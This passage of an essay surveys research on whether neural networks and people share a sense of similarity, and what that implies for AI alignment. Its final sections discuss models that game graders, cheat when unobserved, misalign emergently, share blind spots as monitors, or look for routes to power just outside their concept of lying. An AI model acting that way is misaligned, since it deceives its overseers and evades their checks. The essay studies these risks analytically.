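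It is also unclear which of a model's similarity metrics these tests measure. For the open model Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues compared the model's stated choices with the distances between representations in the part that processes images. The choices correlated with human similarity judgements at 0.70, and the distances at only 0.42. A model's answers about similarity can thus match people's judgements better than its visual representations do. The answers may also vary with the question. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's conceptual structure stayed much the same across cultures, while that of language models changed with the task.

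### Training a network towards human choices

If the difference is largely one of weights, designers might correct it by training on human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They noticed that vision networks handle fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat.

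Training a powerful network directly on the human choices fails because THINGS has so few pictures that the network quickly fits them and forgets much of what it knew. The researchers instead fitted a table W to a strong vision network, as in the earlier study, to make a "teacher" that predicts human choices. It scored 61.7%. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters, then generated millions of triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers trained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

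To test the students, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, from broad distinctions to fine ones. The table shows how often the networks agreed with the most common human answer. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Before training | After training | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
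| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On broad distinctions, the students predicted the majority's answer better than a typical person did. Their uncertainty also became more human, with its correlation to the time people took to answer these triplets rising from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, did about as well as the better vision networks had before this training, and clearly worse than the students.

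The training also improved generalization. When networks learned each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten collections of pictures. All the networks improved on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also did better when the test pictures showed different subtypes of a category from the training pictures, such as different breeds.

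The Dreyfuses would have predicted something close to this, since the networks generalized more as people expect once they shared more of the human sense of similarity. But the networks learned this sense from a record of people's choices, without a human body or a designer's definition of what is alike, so the result counts against Hubert Dreyfus's claim that they would need bodies like ours. It also offers a way round the designer's dilemma, at least for photographs of objects. One weakness of the method is that the choices covered only the THINGS objects, so the teacher had to use its own metric to extend them to a million other photographs. The new human choices show that it mostly did this correctly.

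Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context. A network trained this way uses one set of weights for every purpose, whereas the pilot and the passengers in Goodman's example compare the same bags differently. People and cultures may also differ in their judgements, and some human judgements are poor, so matching them perfectly may not always be desirable.

### Predicting brain activity

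Researchers can also compare a network with the brain. They show people or monkeys a set of pictures and record the responses, either from single neurons or with fMRI, a scan that detects changes in blood flow in small regions of the brain. They then give the same pictures to the network. One method compares the two similarity matrices. Another predicts each response from a weighted sum of the activations f₁, …, fₙ in one of the network's layers:

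predicted response = a₁f₁(x) + … + aₙfₙ(x) + b

The researchers choose the weights to fit the responses to some of the pictures and then check the predictions on the others.

Brain-Score combines many such tests into a ranking of networks. When Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues described it in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), it included five studies that measured how well a network predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. In one of these, two macaques looked at thousands of pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Two more studies compared the networks' behaviour with that of humans and monkeys. Each network got a single score per test, averaged over all the pictures.

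Very different networks can get similar scores, partly because the second method fits its own weights to each network's features. The two versions of the small network described earlier, one favouring shape and the other colour, contain the same features, so a weighted sum could produce exactly the same predictions from either. The test would not detect that the two networks disagree about every red circle. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that fitting very many weights can also inflate scores and fail to identify the networks that really resemble the brain.

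The method of comparison can change how closely a network seems to match people. Du and colleagues tested how well dimensions derived from ChatGPT's choices and from human choices matched fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones when the researchers compared similarity matrices, and 90% as well when they fitted a weighted sum of the dimensions to the scans.

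Networks also get similar scores because they share much of what matches the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that most resembled human brain activity were those that nearly all the networks had learned. Cutting a network down to fewer than ten of these hardly changed its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence that artificial and biological vision have something in common. But we can infer little from a high score about the network's other dimensions, which may differ from ours and from those of other networks.

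Earlier results were less favourable. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with fMRI scans. The networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but not how higher areas do. For artificial objects, they did not fully capture either. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that representations in the higher areas match those of large language models. A system built to process text can therefore resemble the visual brain in some respects without working the same way.

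### Noise that a network takes for a picture

All these comparisons used inputs that researchers had picked. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead used the networks to generate the inputs in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations in some layer of a network as a natural picture, though the two may look nothing alike. For example, a network that measured only average brightness would respond identically to a photograph of a dog and a plain grey square of the same brightness.

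To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a natural picture. They then started from random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to bring the layer's activations closer to the recorded ones. Since each layer works only from the output of the one before it, the later layers also responded almost identically, and the network gave the metamer the same label as the original picture.

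People saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories. They could usually recognize metamers from early layers, but their answers were close to chance for last-layer metamers, many of which looked like noise. At the time of the experiment, three of the five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a test of how well networks predict brain responses. Five networks trained on larger collections had the same problem, as did networks trained without labels and two that recognized spoken words.

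Metamers are roughly the reverse of adversarial examples, because an enormous change to the picture does not change the network's answer. Some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognize, but in every network, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognize than natural pictures. These changes did not always improve how well the network predicted brain responses or resisted adversarial examples.

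Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers too, and how well they recognized them predicted how well people would. The failures therefore come largely from the peculiarities of each network. This supports the Dreyfuses' suspicion that separately trained networks group unfamiliar inputs in their own ways, even if they agree closely about photographs. Metamers would hardly ever occur by accident but, like Yudkowsky's tiny smiley-faces, they matter if something searches for inputs that a network will accept.

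### Two clocks that show the same time

Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions can't show that a network and the brain share a mechanism. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which can predict a mechanical clock's time perfectly although it works differently. In ordinary photographs, many cues occur together. Faces, for instance, share a shape and often a colour and texture, so a network could predict the brain's response to faces from a cue the brain doesn't use.

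They propose changing one thing at a time, as psychologists do, and checking whether the network and people react in the same way. By this standard, they say, networks account for almost none of the findings of psychology. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a test in which people and a network learned to classify objects made of parts and did about equally well. When the experimenters swapped the positions of the parts, so that what had been above was now below, people changed their answers but the network did not. The essay repeats Bowers and colleagues' complaint that peer review rewards studies that highlight similarities and discourages tests that a network might fail.

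Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed with some of this but found it too pessimistic. They wrote that networks change quickly and often come to succeed where they now fail. They also wanted models to both predict and explain, without favouring either. Replying to this and other commentaries, Bowers and his co-authors denied that they wanted researchers to abandon neural networks, but still held that the purpose of a model is to explain.

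Wichmann and colleagues have a point about speed, as the changing results on shape and texture show, and training on human choices has since corrected some of the errors with broad categories. But the argument about the clocks still applies to newer networks, however good their predictions become. The two clocks agree until one needs winding or the other needs a battery. Similarly, a network's mechanism determines how it generalizes to conditions nobody has tested, so a mechanism different from ours is harmless only if it gives the same answers there too.

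### Moral similarity

The odd-one-out studies above don't directly test how networks group honest or cruel acts, because THINGS contains only objects that can be photographed. Encouraging results for objects such as cats could therefore leave the premise about human values untested.

The nearest evidence comes from word ratings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models. Its 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to people on ratings that did not concern the senses or movement, such as ratings of emotion. Both models did worse on sensory and motor ratings, such as how strongly people associate a word with touch. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement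 was associated with its additional training on pictures.

This gives Dreyfus some support, since the models did worst where the body is most involved. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned only by predicting text captured human similarity judgements and matched brain activity, which is less favourable to him. If human values depend more on emotion and social life than on touch and movement, a model may be able to learn a lot about them from text.

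Word ratings are only indirect evidence about moral similarity. A person and a model may both rate "cruel" as a very unpleasant word but disagree about whether a particular act was cruel. The odd-one-out task could test moral similarity with short descriptions of acts. For example, a doctor hides a bad diagnosis from a patient, a seller hides a fault in a car, and a friend hides the plans for a surprise party. Many people would probably pick the party, because it wrongs nobody. A learner that grouped acts by whether they involved a sale would pick the seller. The test would need its own noise ceiling, since people may disagree more about hidden diagnoses than about animals and household objects. Without one, nobody could tell whether a model's grouping was alien or within the normal range of human disagreement.

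## Does convergence answer the safety version of the objection?

A network could group honest and cruel acts exactly as people do and still be dangerous, because it might not care about the difference. For convergence to answer the safety version of the objection, five things would have to be true:

1. Separately trained networks agree with one another about which things are alike.
2. They also agree with people.
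3. The agreement covers values such as honesty as well as objects such as cats.
4. It holds far from the training data, and when a system searches hard for whatever scores best.
5. Training ties the system's goal to the shared concept and not to a proxy.

The evidence for convergence is weaker for the later items on the list. Large networks mostly agree about which inputs are close neighbours, though not about exact distances. They agree fairly well with people about everyday objects, and better after training on human choices. Size alone does not explain the agreement with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* found that the width of a language model's layers predicted its likeness to people better than its overall size or the amount of training text. On strange inputs such as metamers, networks often disagree with people and with one another.

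### Do models agree about values?

Different language models also seem to treat the same values as alike. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, it averaged a model's internal activity over responses that followed the value and subtracted the average over responses that went against it. Comparing the resulting lists of numbers, one per value, gave a table of how similar the model treated the values as being. Across four models from two families, each with two kinds of fine-tuning, these tables had an average correlation of 0.84.

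The similarities also helped to predict how training spreads. Liu and colleagues trained copies of each model on one value at a time and measured how far the copies moved towards the others. If a model sides with a value in a share a of test dilemmas before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Similarity in internal activity had a correlation of up to 0.45 with these effects. When a program compared written descriptions of the values instead, the correlation was only 0.05. How alike two values sound is therefore a poor guide to whether training on one will strengthen the other.

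The figure of 0.84 shows only that the models agree with one another, because Liu and colleagues did not ask people which values are alike. Psychologists have found that ten basic human values form a circle, with related values next to each other. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares models with people by measuring how closely a model's answers reproduce this circle. But a model could reproduce the circle and still judge particular acts differently from us.

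### Learning values with a human sense of similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a more human sense of similarity helps a system learn what people value. They imagine a robot that gets a penalty for stealing candy. It should then avoid other acts its owner considers harmful without having to try each one.

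The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 acts, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. People rated how similar the acts were in all 1,225 pairs, and other people rated each act from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality and honesty. The researchers also obtained a similarity table from each of 20 language models. Each model's table served as the kernel of a simple learning program, so the program generalized from one act to another according to their similarity in that table. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten acts and received roughly the average human rating of that act as its reward. It learned from 25 acts, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning.

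The table shows the correlation between a model's likeness to people and the program's average reward on the unseen acts.

| Scale | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 |
| Compassion | 0.53 |
| Honesty | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.35 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 |

On most scales, models whose similarity judgments were closer to people's tended to generalize better. The match mattered most for pairs of a new act and an old one. When the researchers measured it on those pairs alone, the correlation for honesty rose to 0.60. They also tried a table that treated acts as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. With that table, the program chose an unseen act that people had rated below 50 for morality on about 438 of 1,000 turns, compared with 18 with the human table.

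Wynn and colleagues found no significant effect for difficulty. They suspect people rate difficulty by their own abilities rather than by a shared standard. Difficulty is close to "easy to understand", Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept, so the method failed roughly where he might have expected. But he thinks human values are reflective too, and the method did much better on the scales for those.

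Even for the most human-like model, GPT-4, which is now old, judgements about which acts were alike had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's. When nine chat models played the game directly, the correlation between similarity to people and reward was only 0.1, probably because the models already chose so few bad acts that there was little room to improve. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. They also take the system's goal as given, since the program was built only to seek high human ratings.

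### Seeing what someone else sees

Concepts also matter when a system infers people's values from their behaviour. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a courtyard, but the only way in is through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

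In simple mazes with this structure, a program that inferred only the person's preferences was confidently wrong about them. A program that also inferred what the person understood about the maze got the preferences right. The judgements of 100 human participants were closer to the second program's answers than to the first's.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much such a mistake can cost. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The largest possible loss is proportional to

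γ / (1 − γ)²

which is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The same misunderstanding can therefore do far more damage when an agent plans far ahead.

The successful program modeled how Alice saw the maze without having to represent the maze that way itself. This supports the reply to Yudkowsky that a learner can treat a human concept as a fact about humans. A system might learn what people value even if its own concepts never converged with theirs.

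### What convergence does to the objection

Dreyfus made three separate claims. He held that training examples don't settle what counts as the same type, that networks with the same training may generalize in completely different ways, and that a network must have a body and needs like ours to generalize as we do. Convergence doesn't affect the first claim, because it concerns which generalization learners adopt when the examples allow several. It is strong evidence against the expectation that networks will usually disagree. It also weakens the claim about bodies, since networks without bodies agree with people about many objects and, to a lesser extent, about which acts are alike.

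Convergence bears most directly on one of the four premises behind the safety worry, that a network's similarity metric differs from ours for things people value. It also makes the metric look less like a peculiarity of each learner. But training can still leave the goal undetermined, because a shared concept and a proxy for it may both fit every training example. We also can't infer from convergence what a capable system would do with any remaining difference.

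### Have models found out what goodness is?

Some researchers think that capable models now understand goodness well enough for the agreement to hold in situations no human has labelled. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, the AI safety researcher Davidad says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. If so, more capable systems should tend to have better moral concepts, and making them behave well would be much easier than he once thought.

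Davidad admits that models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who has understood calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. Alfour doesn't think that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such an abstraction. He says that models give contradictory answers about what to do, depending on the prompt, and that human morals also fail badly outside everyday experience. Davidad regained his confidence partly by talking to models about the question. Those conversations are weak evidence because, as both men accept, a model may adapt to the person it is talking to.

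In another discussion, a sceptic argued that people can consult their own reactions to decide whether a strange new situation counts as human flourishing, but an AI can't. A commenter replied that models already extend human moral judgement well to new situations. He guessed that, after a day's reflection, the sceptic would agree more with Claude 4 Opus than with most people. Nobody had tested this guess, but researchers could.

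### Concepts that separate under optimization

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why good judgement in ordinary cases might not be enough. Some people believe, based on the older model Claude Opus 3, that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, handing decisions over to AI looks safer, and refusing to do so might also be risky, because people could retrain good systems to serve narrower ends.

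If the concept is only convergent, it may agree with ours in very many directions and still differ in others. An ordinary image classifier's concept of an apple matches ours on photographs, but the two differ when someone searches for the picture that the classifier rates as most apple-like. The essay warns that a model's concept of goodness could diverge from ours in the same way once people depended on it and a system optimized hard for it.

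How much a difference matters depends on the worst error a system can reach. Suppose a system scores each outcome by its real value to people plus an error, and the error is never larger than ε in either direction. The outcome it ranks highest is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many outcomes it compares. If ε is 1 point on a 100-point scale, people lose at most 2 points.

A rare but large error is more dangerous, as with the counterfeit smiles. If a system's only error is to give one worthless outcome in a million 1,000 points too many, its average error is just 0.001. This system could easily score higher than the safe one on a test of average agreement, but a wide enough search would pick the worthless outcome. Most comparisons between networks and people report averages over ordinary cases, so they can't rule out errors of this kind.

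### Alignment by default

A system could have a perfect concept of goodness and still not act on it. In his 2020 post "Alignment By Default", Wentworth described how ordinary training might lead a system to act on such a concept. The system first learns to predict a lot of data about the world, including people, and so forms a concept of what people value. Developers then train it on an imperfect measure of those values, such as human ratings. Because the system already has the concept, it may come to aim at human values themselves, despite mistakes in the ratings.

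A learner that already has the concept needs far fewer examples to identify it. If it has a million concepts and each example rules out half of those that remain, about 20 examples will single one out. A learner choosing among all possible ways of sorting pictures would need a label for every picture.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument about language models in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. They have to understand "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. By contrast, evolution could not have made our ancestors aim directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of doing so. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, adds that anyone who counts models' bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence should count their good behaviour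 as well.

Wentworth nevertheless gave alignment by default only about a 10% chance of working. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, by another author, started from roughly the same estimate and raised it to perhaps 30% because of later advances in AI. Wentworth repeated his 10% estimate in 2023, although he expected the part about natural abstractions to work.

He also said later that the 2020 post had not made clear his doubts about whether values are natural abstractions. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely candidates, though perhaps only in a world made up mainly of human minds. A commenter suggested that a system might form a concept of human values even if they are not natural abstractions. Most civilizations would have a concept of a sphere but not of the shape of a human body, yet aliens who dealt with us would soon need a concept of that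 shape. Similarly, a system that deals with people would probably form some concept of whatever they value.

### Sharing a concept without sharing the aim

Wentworth is pessimistic mainly because he expects the system to have other concepts that fit the training better. A reader of his post pointed out that a system that predicts people will also represent what people say about their values, probably with a separate concept for each of several groups. Human ratings are something people say, so one of these concepts is likely to match the ratings more closely than human values do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. In the calculation above, 20 examples are enough only if some of them distinguish the intended concept from competing ones.

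Two chess players may think about the board in the same terms, such as material and king safety, while each tries to beat the other. A system could learn that people dislike cheating without disliking it itself, and that knowledge would help it cheat when nobody was looking. Training might favour a system that had some other goal and used its understanding of what its trainers wanted to earn high scores. The later version of o3 was reliably honest only when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and models with emergent misalignment behaved badly even though they seemed to distinguish good behaviour from bad as we do.

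*Why Care About Natural Latents?* draws the same distinction. It argues that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough for a system to pursue human values, because the system must build its own goals out of the concepts people use.

Comparing networks with one another won't expose a wrong goal if they all learned the same proxy. Systems that learn from similar raters may all learn to produce whatever looks right to those raters, and they may agree more closely as they get better at it. That would also weaken the safeguard of having one AI check another. Suppose each of three checkers misses one harmful plan in ten. All three will miss the same plan only once in 1,000 cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but once in ten if they all miss the same plans.

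In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth proposes learning enough about abstraction to read a system's internal concepts, find a good target among them and redirect the system's search towards it. He mentions the same technique in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Under this plan, convergence would help researchers recognize the concept they want, but they would still have to connect the system's goal to it. Their methods for reading networks would also have to keep working in new situations.

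### Does the concept have to be exactly right?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will end up with strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training, and that powerful systems will pursue those drives with catastrophic results. Carlsmith grants that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world worth almost nothing to us, and that current methods are likely to produce motives at least that wrong. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and avoid building ones that optimize the long-term future for their own goals.

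Such a refusal concerns actions, not their results. A person who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if adversarial examples fool it. Similarly, a system's concept of seizing power only has to be right for the opportunities the system actually gets, and developers can limit those.

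But people will also want some systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money without breaking the law, and wanting the result gives a system a reason to get around the rule. A system that refuses to lie may look for a route to power that falls just outside its concept of lying. This tests the edges of that concept, much as an adversarial search tests the edges of the concept of an apple. Carlsmith regards this as a real problem, especially for a system with many ways to take over. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do the first time a mistake could be disastrous.

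Carlsmith and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about whether machines' motives will be alien than about how forcefully the systems will act on the differences and what chances they will have to do so. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research before anyone builds stronger ones. If systems are smarter than people and have strange motives, relying on them to turn down power seems to him extremely dangerous.
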